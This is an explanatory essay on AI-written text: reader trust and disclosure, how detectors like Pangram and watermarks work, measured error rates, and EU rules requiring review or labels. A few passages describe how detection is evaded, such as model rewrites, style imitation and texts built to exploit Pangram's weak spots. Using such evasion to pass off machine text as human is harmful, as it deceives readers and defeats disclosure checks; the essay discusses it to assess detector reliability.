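Max Spero, a founder of Pangram, which sells a detector, asks in Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram dreams of a slop-free future* why he should read a newsletter that its writer won't bother to write. People with nothing to sell feel the same way. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Why AI detectors can’t solve the problem they were built for*, critics of the Druckenmiller op-ed accused it of being cheap, not wrong. In a survey by Cynthia Dunlop, cited in The Observation Deck's *The revolt of the reader* (2026), 78 percent of 668 software developers said they stop reading immediately when they detect a language model's writing. People who answer such a survey may dislike AI writing more than most, and they can only abandon the pieces they notice.

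Some experimental evidence also suggests that knowing a machine wrote a text affects how readers judge the effort behind it. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes an experiment by Rae in which labels that mentioned AI made a text's creator seem less qualified and less hard-working, but did not change how far readers trusted the text's quality. For fiction, *Know Your Author* (2026) proposes that readers may enjoy a story less if they believe it took seconds to generate, even if every word is the same.

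Effort was always a rough guide to the quality of a text. A practised columnist can write 800 smooth words in a morning with little thought, and someone writing in a second language may labour for days over a clumsy page. Using AI also doesn't mean that the writer made no effort. McPhee (2026), in *Substack promotes human content with ‘scan for AI’ feature*, quotes Monica Herbet, a newsletter writer who uses AI. She wrote that "the presence of AI does not prove the absence of a human", and says that the stories, the opinions and the final judgement are hers.

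Signatures would not fully replace the effort that writing used to take. Like effort, signing is a burden on the writer, because it puts her reputation at risk, but her reputation suffers only if the text turns out to be false and somebody notices. That risk gives her a reason to be accurate. It does very little for the councillor, who would still have 300 signed letters and no idea which to open first.

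Effort and accountability overlap, because the effort of writing was also evidence of care. Someone who spent a weekend on a letter about a bypass had probably looked up the traffic figures, which is the kind of diligence that Moran asks of a speaker. Fluent text used to take effort to produce, so it gave readers at least a hint of this diligence. Now that it takes little effort, readers of a signed text have to take the signer's diligence on trust.

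### Wanting a person at the other end

Chris Best (2026), who runs the newsletter platform Substack, makes a different argument in *Against Claudefishing*, an essay he published in July to announce a tool that lets readers scan posts with Pangram. The title plays on "catfishing", which means luring people online with a false identity. Best objects to a mismatch between what readers expect and what they get, especially when they spend their attention on something "with no human thought on the other end". He writes that if he wants Claude's opinion, he'll ask Claude. He doesn't object to the use of AI itself, and he grants that plenty of good work involves it.

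Best quotes the essayist Freddie deBoer, who says he seeks out art made by people because he is looking for other humans and what they reveal of themselves. He says that fooling him about this "is just a con". On this view, the quality of the text doesn't matter. A reader who discovers that a model wrote a moving memoir of a childhood in Ohio has lost what she was looking for, even if the facts are true of somebody.

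A signature can't satisfy a reader's interest in how a text was written. Suppose a widow receives a letter of condolence from an old friend of her husband's. The friend asked a chatbot for a draft, read it carefully, agreed with every sentence and signed it. His endorsement is complete, but part of what comforts her is the thought that he spent half an hour at his desk remembering her husband, and that didn't happen.

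Newspapers print something similar to this letter every week. Russell and colleagues found AI-generated answers in *Dear Annie*, a popular advice column, and the detector Pangram flagged part of the Washington Post's advice to a lonely reader as AI-generated. The advice may have been sensible, but people who write to an advice columnist could have asked a chatbot and chose to write to the columnist instead.

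Best wants to protect human thought, but he concedes that Pangram can't detect "whether great human care went into creating" a text. Someone who types out a tired opinion by hand will pass. Two days before Best's essay, deBoer (2026) complained in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* that the detector had flagged a section of one of his essays, although he never uses a language model to write or edit. Readers who care most about a human origin would do better with a trusted writer's declaration of how they work, and Best's platform now invites writers to post one under the heading "How I make this".

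### Schoolwork

The case for caring whether a machine wrote a text is easiest to make in schools. The Observation Deck notes in passing that writing forces people to test and distil their ideas. A history teacher who sets an essay on the causes of the First World War wants her pupils to do that testing and distilling, and to see how well each of them can do it. She doesn't need their accounts of the causes for her own use.

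Suppose a pupil hands in a chatbot's essay about 1914 with a signed note saying that he has checked it and will answer for every claim. Even if the note is sincere, and would satisfy Schuklenk if the essay were a journal article, it is useless to the teacher. Nobody will rely on the essay to learn about 1914, so its claims don't need a guarantor. The teacher relies on the essay as evidence about the pupil, and its value as evidence depends on who wrote it.

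She might still question him about it, and if he can defend the argument, he has learned something. Her questions would test his understanding of the war but not his ability to build an argument from scratch, which may be what she was trying to teach.

### How readers respond to labels

Fast Company Middle East reports that 94 percent of readers say they want AI use disclosed, but 42 percent trust an article less when they see a disclosure. Experiments support the finding that disclosure lowers trust.

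In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants that people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less. They call this a paradox, because honesty normally increases trust. They trace the loss of trust to legitimacy, roughly whether someone seems to be doing the work in an accepted way. It made no difference whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The loss was smaller among people with favourable attitudes to technology, but it didn't disappear.

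According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, trust fell even when gentler disclosures said that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed its output. It fell further when somebody else exposed the use of AI, for instance with a detector. Somebody else exposed Druckenmiller's use of AI, though he didn't seem to mind.

Readers in these experiments were reacting to what someone told them about a text, and the prose itself may have no such effect. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) tested unlabeled posts that AI had refined and found no general loss of trust. Readers may therefore give a writer full credit for AI-assisted text and withdraw that credit only when they learn that AI helped, a risk that *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025)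 also points out.

The size of the penalty seems to depend on how much readers think the AI did. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier findings that readers mark down AI-generated writing more than AI-edited writing, and that the label "AI-generated" lowers ratings mainly when people take it to mean that no human was involved. One study of machine-learning experts found no penalty for research paper abstracts, and the experts liked the model-edited version best.

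So defenders of signatures would recommend the label "AI-assisted, and reviewed by [name]", which ought to do better than one that says only "AI-generated". Very few researchers have tested anything like it, and none of the experiments described here put a reviewer's name on the label.

The closest study is *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), in which 40 people read short news articles that ChatGPT had produced from real reports. Everyone began with articles that carried no notice. In later sessions, the articles carried either a single line saying that an AI tool had been used or a paragraph that described what the AI had done, said that human journalists or editors had reviewed the article, and gave an email address for reporting errors. Trust scores and willingness to subscribe held steady with the single line and fell with the paragraph. This is only weak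 evidence against endorsement as a safeguard, because the paragraph both mentioned human review and gave far more detail about the AI's role, and either could have caused the drop. The sample was also small, and readers could not hold an unnamed journalist at an invented news outlet accountable.

Readers were also more likely to check an article's source when it carried a notice, especially a detailed one. Checking sources may do more for accuracy than trust does. About two-thirds of the participants said they preferred the detailed notices, even though those notices lowered trust.

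Glessmer (2025) quotes a study of medical advice by Shekar and colleagues, in which participants rated AI-generated answers at least as highly as doctors' answers but trusted answers more when they believed a doctor had given them. Labelling an answer as the work of a doctor assisted by AI brought no significant improvement. But that label didn't identify a particular doctor, and having help from AI isn't quite the same as vouching for the result.

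Leysen and colleagues took 150 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, changed only the statement about AI use, and had six AI reviewers rate the results. Stating that AI had helped with writing, code or research made no significant difference compared with stating that the authors had used no AI. According to another version of the statement, an AI agent had planned and run the experiments and drafted the paper, while the authors had reviewed each step and took responsibility for the content. Despite this fairly full endorsement, three of the six reviewers marked the paper down significantly. All six marked it down when the statement said that AI had done everything. That last version also left out the sentence about responsibility, so the experiment can't isolate that sentence's effect. Human reviewers may also react differently.

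Researchers could easily test whether readers care who takes responsibility for a text. They could show everyone the same article and vary only the notice. One group would see "AI-generated", a second "AI-assisted", and a third "AI-assisted and reviewed by an editor". A fourth would see the third group's notice plus the editor's name, qualifications and contact details. If the fourth group trusted the article no more than the third, that would weaken the claim that readers care.

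If AI-generated news does contain more false claims, a reader who becomes warier on seeing the label is using what she knows rather than showing prejudice. She will be unfair to the journalist who checked every line, but she can't tell that journalist from one who didn't.

### Being honest about origin

People who think the signature matters most can accept nearly all of this. They can say that the councillor wants help deciding what to read, the teacher wants to know what her pupil can do, and the widow wants to feel close to someone who knew her husband. These are good reasons to care about who or what wrote a text, but none of them concerns who will answer for a false statement. A view about accountability doesn't have to serve every purpose people have for reading.

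The reply works as long as nobody has misled anybody. If the friend lets the widow believe that he wrote the letter himself, he has deceived her, and she can reproach him for hiding its origin even though every sentence is true and he means them all. DeBoer's word "con" describes this kind of wrong, which a careful review of the text does nothing to prevent.

How often readers are deceived about who wrote a signed text depends on what they expect. Hardly anyone feels cheated on learning that a president had a speechwriter, but most people would feel cheated by a ghostwritten love letter. Op-eds fall in between, which is why Spiers and Tofel could disagree about them. If readers expect the signer's own words, she has to tell them about the AI to avoid deceiving them. Schilke and Reimann's evidence suggests that she will lose some trust if she tells them, and more if she keeps quiet and somebody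 finds out.

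## How reliably can machine origin be detected?

A writer who hides her use of AI risks exposure, and the risk depends largely on what she used it for. The best detectors of 2026 almost never flag human writing, and they catch nearly everything a model writes in response to a plain request. They do much worse when a model has rewritten a person's draft, and they fail to detect text from some new models until the detectors' developers update them.

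### From a text to a score

Pangram is a classifier, a neural network trained on labelled examples to tell human writing from machine writing. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) describes how Pangram's developers made the examples. They took texts by people and had language models write a "mirror" of each one with closely matching content, so that the network had to learn differences in wording rather than in subject. They then ran the classifier over a large pool of human writing, had models mirror the texts it wrongly flagged, and trained it again. This concentrates the training on the human texts that look most like a machine's, and is meant to lower the *false positive rate*, the share of human-written texts that a detector wrongly flags.

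Pangram splits a document into segments, scores each one and combines the results. According to the company's documentation, quoted in eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, a segment's score is the probability that the text is AI-generated plus half the probability that it is AI-assisted. A segment with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 would score 0.7.

According to the newsletter Tech Trenches, Pangram's founder Max Spero said in July that version 3.3 classifies each segment of roughly 150 to 350 words as a whole. If a model wrote 50 words of a 200-word segment, Pangram may label the whole segment AI. So an overall score of 54 percent doesn't mean that a model wrote 54 percent of the words. It also isn't the probability that a model wrote the text.

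A likelihood-based detector works differently. It runs the text through a language model, which estimates how probable each word was, given the words before it. After "the ambulance took her to", the word "hospital" is likely and "Lisbon" is not. The detector averages these estimates into a figure called *perplexity*, which measures how much the text surprises the model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

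Here N is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th word. If every word had a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Chatbots tend to choose probable words, so low perplexity is evidence that a machine wrote the text. The research group Epoch AI notes that the commercial detector GPTZero combines perplexity with "burstiness", or how much perplexity varies across the text.

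*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) points out that people write predictable prose too. Technical writers follow standard phrasing, and people writing in a second language may keep to familiar words. (Schnell, a mathematical scientist, has the same name as the Dartmouth provost whose Washington Post column Pangram flagged.)

### The limit that no detector can beat

However a detector computes its score, it sorts all possible texts into those it flags and those it doesn't. Its *true positive rate* is the share of machine-written texts it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of human-written texts it flags. The true positive rate minus the false positive rate measures how well the detector separates machine text from human text. This difference can't exceed the *total variation distance* between human and machine text, which is 0 if people and machines are equally likely to write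 any given text and 1 if no text could come from both.

Suppose only three thank-you letters are possible: one formal, one chatty and one eccentric. A model writes the formal letter 70 percent of the time, the chatty one 30 percent and the eccentric one never. People write them 20, 50 and 30 percent of the time. The best detector flags only the formal letter. It catches 70 percent of the model's letters and wrongly flags 20 percent of people's, a gap of 50 percentage points. Flagging the chatty letter as well would catch all of the model's letters but wrongly flag 70 percent of people's, reducing the gap to 30 points.

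The total variation distance is the largest gap that any detector could achieve, which is 0.5 here. Adding up the differences in probability for each letter (0.5, 0.2 and 0.3) and halving the total gives the same answer:

TV = ½ × Σ |M(x) − H(x)|

M(x) and H(x) are the probabilities that a machine and a person write text x. The limit holds because the best detector flags exactly those texts for which M(x) is greater than H(x). Failing to flag one of those texts would lower the true positive rate more than the false positive rate, and flagging any other text would raise the false positive rate at least as much as the true positive rate. In Schnell's version of the limit, if half of all texts are machine-written, no detector's average error can be lower than ½(1 − TV), or 25 percent for the thank-you letters.

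Nobody knows this distance for real writing, and it varies with the writer and the model. But test results can give a lower bound. If a detector catches 97 percent of the machine texts in a large collection and flags almost none of the human ones, the distance for texts like those must be at least about 0.97. The overlap is evidently small for ordinary chatbot prose, though it can grow if somebody reworks the text. A longer text usually gives a detector more evidence.

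### What independent tests found

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, ranging from novels to restaurant reviews, and had four models write matching versions. Pangram made essentially no errors on either human or machine text when passages were medium or long. GPTZero and a third commercial product, Originality.ai, were less accurate, and an open-source detector did little better than chance. All three commercial detectors lost accuracy on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth, the authors' business school. When Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the same three products, Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 of 495 human passages, 16 of them fiction, while Pangram and GPTZero flagged none.

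The newest large comparison, *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 1 December 2026), used 24 public collections of essays, news, fiction and other writing. The detector Pangram 4.1 caught 97 percent of the fully AI-generated texts and flagged none of 9,687 human-written English texts. One of the paper's authors works at Pangram, but the result agrees with outside tests.

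Desai and colleagues also found that ordinary chatbots now match it. When simply asked to judge who wrote each text, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon also caught 97 percent, with one false positive. In May 2026, critics mocked the literary magazine Granta for asking Claude whether AI had written a prize-winning story. Desai and colleagues think Granta's only mistake was asking a few months before chatbots could judge this well.

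Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) report much worse detection results in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They took 4,000 abstracts published in the journal PNAS before ChatGPT existed and had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite each one by reducing it to key points and then expanding those into a new abstract. They then ran 400 rewrites per version through Pangram 3.3.2, which classified 6.5 percent of GPT-5's rewrites as fully human and 79.8 percent of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. It wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts.

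*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports similar results for web pages. Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 pages from a control period, but missed 29 percent of the machine text in a non-English collection.

| Test | Version of Pangram | Human texts wrongly flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 2025 version | Almost none of 1,992 | Almost none |
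| Epoch AI | 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 written from a plain request |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 3.3.2 | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5% to 79.8% of rewritten abstracts, depending on the model |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 4 | 2 of 20,100 | 29% of non-English texts |
| Desai and colleagues | 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | 3% of fully AI-generated texts |

Across the last four tests, Pangram wrongly flagged three of about 35,000 human texts, or roughly one in 12,000, which is close to the company's own figure of one in 10,000. A flag is therefore strong evidence that a model was involved. The rate at which Pangram misses machine text varies, so a result of "human" is much weaker evidence that no model was involved.

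Pangram missed rewrites by Muse-Glimmer because it hadn't learned how they differ from human writing, not because the two overlap too much to tell apart. Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detector on that model's rewrites, and it caught 97.4 percent of them while flagging 1 percent of human abstracts. When they trained a detector only on Meta's earlier models, it caught 3.8 percent of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, although the same approach had caught 99.2 percent of the previous Meta model's rewrites. The biggest failures came with models whose vocabulary differed most from that of their predecessors. In May 2026, Pangram admitted that some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human, and released an update to fix it. It has also retired the version that Nakajima and Mizuno tested.

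Running many detectors side by side catches more machine text but also wrongly flags more human writing. Nakajima and Mizuno tried 23 detectors, each trained on one model and each wrongly flagging 1 percent of human abstracts. Together they caught nearly all the rewrites but also flagged about 12 percent of the human abstracts.

These results are for texts that nobody designed to fool the detector. In Epoch AI's test, all three products missed more AI text when a model imitated a particular author's style, especially in scientific writing. Alexios Mantzarlis, a journalist quoted by the Reuters Institute, built a set of AI texts to exploit Pangram's weak spots, and Pangram classified most of them as human. Detectors are therefore better at catching careless users of AI than those who try to avoid detection.

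Developers can reduce false accusations by raising the threshold, the score above which a detector flags a text, but the detector then misses more machine writing. Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first decide how many false accusations it can tolerate, say one in 200, and then compare how much machine writing each detector catches at that rate. An overall accuracy figure can hide poor performance at the chosen rate. *ARB* (2026), a collection of texts for testing detectors, warns that a detector can rank machine texts above human ones fairly well on average, yet catch almost none of them when it may wrongly flag only 1 percent of human texts.

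### Writers using a second language

Many people's distrust of detectors goes back to a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues, which Schnell describes. They ran seven popular detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3 percent of the essays as AI-written. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6 percent, so help from AI made the essays look more human. The detectors relied directly or indirectly on perplexity, which the plainer vocabulary of the original essays had lowered.

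Those results are for 2023 products, and Pangram was not among the seven. Newer evidence is more reassuring. Schnell cites work from 2024 in which researchers built detectors for essays from an American graduate admissions test and found no disadvantage for non-native writers. Pangram (2026) says version 3.3 reduced false positives on non-native English. Tech Trenches reports that when researchers in Brussels tested Pangram in June on 40 academic papers by non-native English speakers, it flagged none.

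Forty papers are too few to establish a very low false positive rate, since a detector that wrongly flagged 7 percent of such papers would still have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none of the 40. The papers were also at least 4,000 words long, which makes detection easier, and Tech Trenches points out that nobody has run the same test on 150-word posts. When Pangram flagged the Dartmouth provost's column, he told Semafor that detectors "are biased against non-native English speakers, such as myself". There is good evidence that this was true of detectors in 2023, but little that it is true of Pangram.

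### What a flag is worth

A detector's false positive rate is the chance that it flags a text written by a person. But an editor with a flagged text wants to know the chance that a machine wrote it, which also depends on how common machine-written texts are, known as the *base rate*.

Suppose that 1 percent of 100,000 texts are machine-written, and that a detector catches 95 percent of those. It correctly flags 950 of the 1,000 machine texts. If its false positive rate is 1 percent, it also flags 990 of the 99,000 human texts, so more than half of its flags are wrong. If the rate is 0.01 percent, it flags only about 10 human texts, and 99 percent of its flags are right. In general, with a base rate b, a true positive rate T and a false positive rate F:

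share of flags that are right = bT / (bT + (1 − b)F)

This calculation helps in judging a count that Semafor published two days after the Druckenmiller op-ed. Albergotti ran Pangram on 310 guest pieces from the previous month's Wall Street Journal, Washington Post and New York Times. It labelled 10 of them as AI and another 40 as partly AI. At the false-positive rate of 0.01 percent that Pangram's spokesperson gave him, about 0.03 false flags would be expected if all 310 pieces were human-written. Even at 0.1 percent, nearer to what Russell and colleagues found when they tested an earlier version of Pangram on pre-ChatGPT opinion pieces, the expected number is about 0.3. So probably at most one of the 10 flags is wrong. With a detector that wrongly flagged 1 percent of human texts, about three of the 10 could have been mistakes.

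The 40 partial flags are less certain. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on application essays from before ChatGPT. It found very few false positives when only the label "AI" counted, but a much higher rate for Pangram when "mixed" results counted too. Albergotti concluded that, if the tool is accurate, the other 260 contributors had relied only on themselves, or perhaps on a subordinate. This inference is the weakest of all, because Pangram labeled so many rewritten abstracts as human.

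Mantzarlis thinks Pangram is "probably a pretty solid tool" for estimating how much of a newsroom's output is AI-generated, but he is extremely worried about people using it to judge individuals. On the figures above, a single flag on an op-ed is very likely to be right. His worry is still reasonable, because the number of people wrongly accused grows with the number of scans. At a false positive rate of one in 10,000, a million scans of human-written posts would produce about 100 false accusations. The errors may also be concentrated on certain people. Someone whose natural style resembles a chatbot's could be flagged repeatedly, even if the average error rate is low. When an article looks suspicious, Mantzarlis recommends comparing it with the reporter's older work, checking the document's history and talking to the reporter.

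### Scanning on Substack

Since 21 July 2026, any reader of a Substack newsletter has been able to run this kind of test on it by selecting "scan for AI text" from a menu, and Pangram returns a percentage. Axios' *Substack bets readers want to pay for content written by humans* (2026) reports that the tool covers posts, notes and comments of more than 100 words published after the launch. Writers can scan their drafts first, and they can report and remove a result they think is mistaken. They can also turn off scanning for a post, but readers then see a notice that detection is unavailable, which Tech Trenches calls "its own kind of verdict".

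Some writers objected immediately. 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a ‘Witch Hunt’* quotes Alice Lemee, a ghostwriter, who fears that one false accusation could damage a writer's reputation almost irreversibly. Mack Collier, who uses AI to improve his posts, refused to apologise for it. Sam Illingworth, a professor who writes a newsletter about AI, complained that such tools begin from suspicion and leave no room for dialogue. Substack replied that it wanted to give readers more context, not to penalise AI-assisted writing, and that scans don't affect which posts it promotes.

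Some of the trouble arose because Pangram judges whole segments. It scored a section of one of deBoer's old essays as entirely AI but the complete essay as entirely human, both with high confidence. DeBoer could also change how it classified a passage by changing the text around it. According to Tech Trenches, Spero replied that anyone can trick a classifier on purpose, and that such cases reveal little about its error rate on ordinary writing. That is a fair reply to the deliberate tricks, but it doesn't apply to the old essay, which was ordinary writing.

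Illingworth liked one part of the launch, the "How I make this" statement, which readers see when they scan a post. Substack published some early examples. One, "No AI to see here darlings!", describes only the writer's process. Another writer says English is not their first language and that AI "shapes the prose, never the substance". A third describes using AI for editing and background research, then adds, "Any errors or omissions are mine." A former editor compares Claude to a team of reporters whose drafts he checks before he has to "face the critics (and lawyers) the next day". The last two writers also accept responsibility for the result, which a scan could not have shown.

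### How a watermark works

A provider that controls the model can watermark its text, so that detection doesn't depend on guessing from style. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude models would do this to comply with an EU duty on providers to mark AI output. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text.

A language model writes one word at a time, choosing each from a list of candidates. After "The weather today was cold and", both "overcast" and "grey" would do, and normally a random number determines the choice. With the watermark, the choice depends instead on a secret key and the few preceding words. The choices still look random to a reader, and every word still comes from the model's usual candidates. But anyone who has the key can count how often the words in a text match the choices the key would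 produce.

As a simplified example, suppose a text contains 200 places where two words were equally good, and the key favours one of the two each time. A person who has never seen the key will match it about 100 times, give or take about seven, while a watermarked text will match it all 200 times. If an editor's changes scramble half of those places, about 150 matches remain, still far more than chance would produce. Total variation still limits what the key's holder can detect, but the two kinds of text overlap far less for her than for readers without the key.

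The method works only where the model can choose between words. Anthropic says that the signal is weak in short texts and sparse in factual passages, where only one word may be right. If Claude corrects only the grammar and punctuation of a person's draft, it may change too few words for the watermark to be detected. Rewriting every word removes the watermark.

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate their own press releases could end up with an AI signature on them. Translation is the clearer case, because Claude chooses every word. If a mayor writes a speech in Polish and has Claude translate it into English, the English text will be fully watermarked, though every idea in it is hers. Las Vergnas notes that Pangram's documentation puts AI translations outside what the detector is designed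 to judge, so it doesn't help here.

Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". Its key works only for Claude's text, so testing for another company's watermark would require that company's key. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* describes Anthropic as the first major lab to carry out the EU requirement and says many others have agreed to follow.

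For now, most readers can't check text for a watermark themselves. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists watermarks for all the company's current models as of early December, but Anthropic offers the detector only to approved organisations such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and educational bodies, and to some businesses that need it for compliance. Other readers may not need the detector much. When Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, it named the right company for 98 percent of them from the wording alone.

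### Mixed text

Most tests compare texts written entirely by people with texts generated entirely by models, but real writers mix the two. Schnell describes one writer who has AI correct only her grammar, another who writes every sentence from an AI outline, and a third who supplies an argument, gets a draft back and rewrites every paragraph. People disagree about which of these texts are "AI-written", and a detector can't settle this disagreement because somebody had to choose a definition before training it.

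Measured accuracy depends on how much AI editing is needed for a text to count as AI prose. The benchmarks that Desai and colleagues used count any human text that has passed through a model, and in the lightest edits the model changed a median of 2 percent of the words. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only when the editing passes a certain threshold. Its labels would therefore differ from the benchmarks' on many lightly edited texts without either being wrong, so Desai and colleagues didn't score Pangram on this category. By the benchmarks' definition, the best chatbots identified the prose correctly in about 80 percent of the AI-edited texts, compared with 96 percent or more of the fully AI-generated ones.

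In *AI-generated content, trust and authorship*, Cable shows how mixed the origins of a single article can be. She wrote a first draft by hand, had ChatGPT transcribe it, approved its copy-edits one at a time, asked it to criticise her logic, and occasionally pasted in a sentence it had improved. She concludes that a watermark can show that AI was involved but not who the author is.

Desai and colleagues also asked chatbots to judge who came up with the *ideas* in a text, meaning its claims, events and organisation, separately from who wrote the prose. On a sample of 860 texts, Claude Fable 5.2 was right about the ideas 97 percent of the time. If such results hold up for op-eds, an editor could test Druckenmiller's claim that "it's my message" instead of relying on years of acquaintance. The hardest case, and the one that would worry an editor most, was a person putting a model's ideas into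 her own words. Fable 5.2 was right in 98 percent of those cases, while another leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, was right in 30 percent. Even if a chatbot suggested an idea, the person can come to believe it and be ready to defend it.

At the end of his own paper, Schnell explains that GPT-5.6 Pro generated early suggestions for the structure and title, as well as parts of the first drafts. He rewrote most sections, checked the cited literature, rejected claims he judged inaccurate, and takes full responsibility for the result. A perfect detector could identify every phrase of the model's that survived, but it could not detect his checking where the draft was already right, because that checking didn't change the text.

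## Which rules already rest on a signature, and what do they require?

No detector can find the checking that Schnell did, but an institution can require somebody to check a text and answer for the result, and several already do. The European Union requires this by law for some published text. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, require a person to sign off on every change to the code. arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, holds authors responsible for whatever a chatbot wrote for them. Medical journals and ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, do the same and also ask authors to disclose their use of AI.

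| Rule | What the responsible person vouches for | Review required | Must they disclose AI use? | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Nothing to the reader, but someone must hold legal responsibility for publishing the text | Yes, including fact-checking | Only if nobody reviewed the text or nobody holds responsibility | A fine |
| Linux kernel | The right to submit the code, and full responsibility for it | Yes, of all AI-generated code | No fixed tag since October 2026, but maintainers still want to know | Maintainers can refuse the change |
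| arXiv | Everything in the paper | Yes, of AI output | Yes, if the use was significant | A one-year ban, then peer review before posting |
| Medical journals (ICMJE and COPE) | The final version and the integrity of the work | Yes | Yes | Rejection, correction or retraction |
| ICLR 2026 | Everything in the paper | Not spelled out, but authors answer for errors | Yes | Rejection without review |

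### Label it or review it

Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies and professionals who use AI to write or alter a text, and publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest, must tell readers that AI generated or altered it. They are exempt if someone has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation also holds *editorial responsibility* for publishing it.

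In July, the European Commission explained how it reads this rule in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. On the Commission's reading, texts that communicate opinions count as informing the public, as do texts that communicate facts. Matters of public interest include politics, public health, consumer safety and any economic or cultural development that people might debate. An AI-generated summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision therefore needs a label unless somebody reviewed it. A fantasy novel, a consultant's advice to a client and a notice on a company's internal network don't need one. The rule covers an article that a chatbot drafted in July and a website published in September.

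Druckenmiller's op-ed appeared three weeks after the rule took effect, and bond yields are clearly a matter of public interest. The rule can also apply to people outside the EU who expect readers there. But it covers only a *deployer*, which the law defines as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for purely personal purposes. The Journal may not have been one, because the Commission excludes organisations that only distribute AI text made by someone else. Druckenmiller did use the AI, but it is debatable whether an investor writing about bonds in a newspaper is acting professionally. If the rule did cover him, Gigot's assurance that the op-ed was Druckenmiller's genuine opinion would not have removed the need for a label. Ordinary editing at the Journal might have, if it included fact-checking.

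### What counts as a review

The European Commission defines human review as the deliberate examination of a text's substance, including at least fact-checking, by one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The alternative is editorial control, in which someone such as an editor-in-chief has the power to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds and uses that power in practice. Editorial control also includes checking facts and making sure that sources are trustworthy.

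Requiring reviewers to have relevant knowledge addresses the earlier worry about signers who can't judge what they sign. If a water company's website carries an AI-drafted notice about lead, the chief executive's approval doesn't count as human review unless she knows something about water chemistry. Her chemist's approval would count if he compared the figures with the laboratory's report.

The Commission doesn't count correcting spelling or grammar as review, nor having an editorial policy, running the text through an automated check, or approving it without engaging with what it says. In one of its examples, one AI system writes articles, another edits them, and a human editor checks the grammar before publication, so the articles need a label. In another, an AI-generated safety warning doesn't need a label because a public official approves it before an agency sends it out.

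An article also loses the exemption if a colleague has a chatbot rewrite it to make it livelier after an editor has approved it, because the editor approved a different text. The Commission limits this to *substantive* changes, so running a spelling checker after sign-off should be safe. News sites that use software to summarize or shorten approved articles will need to review the new versions too, or label them.

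### Who answers, and who can find out

Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for publishing the text, including for the review. An individual, an editorial board or the company that owns the newspaper can hold it. The European Commission says the holder's identity and contact details should be public and easy to find. A website can put them in its terms and conditions, but it can't put the label there, because the Commission considers that readers often skip terms of use. A reader of an unlabelled article may therefore have to search for the responsible party, and may find a company's name or a job title.

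A signature can imply five claims, and the law requires two or three of them to be true. Someone must have read and checked the text, and someone must be accountable for it. These can be different people, the reviewer can stay anonymous, and nobody has to believe what the text says.

Article 50(4) also doesn't require anyone to tell the reader that a review took place. An AI-drafted article that qualifies for the exemption can look exactly like one a journalist wrote by hand, or like one a publisher carelessly failed to label. The exemption requires the review and the responsibility that an honest endorsement would report, but not the endorsement itself. A publisher who wants readers to know about them has to volunteer a line such as "reviewed by our health editor".

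A publisher that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower. National regulators enforce the rule, and anyone who thinks a publisher has broken it can complain to them.

The fine for breaching Article 50(4) is for a missing label, not for a false statement. A website that labels its AI-generated articles and publishes them unread complies even if half the statistics are invented. A newspaper whose fact-checker checks an article properly but misses one mistake presumably complies too. People harmed by a false article must rely on other laws, such as those on defamation or consumer protection. Schilke and Reimann found that people who disclose their use of AI are trusted less, which gives publishers a commercial reason to say they reviewed a text.

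### What the code of practice adds

The EU also has a voluntary code that gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. Independent experts drew it up, and the European Commission published it in June 2026. About 190 signatories had joined by the end of July, including companies that build AI systems and organisations that use them, according to the Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* page.

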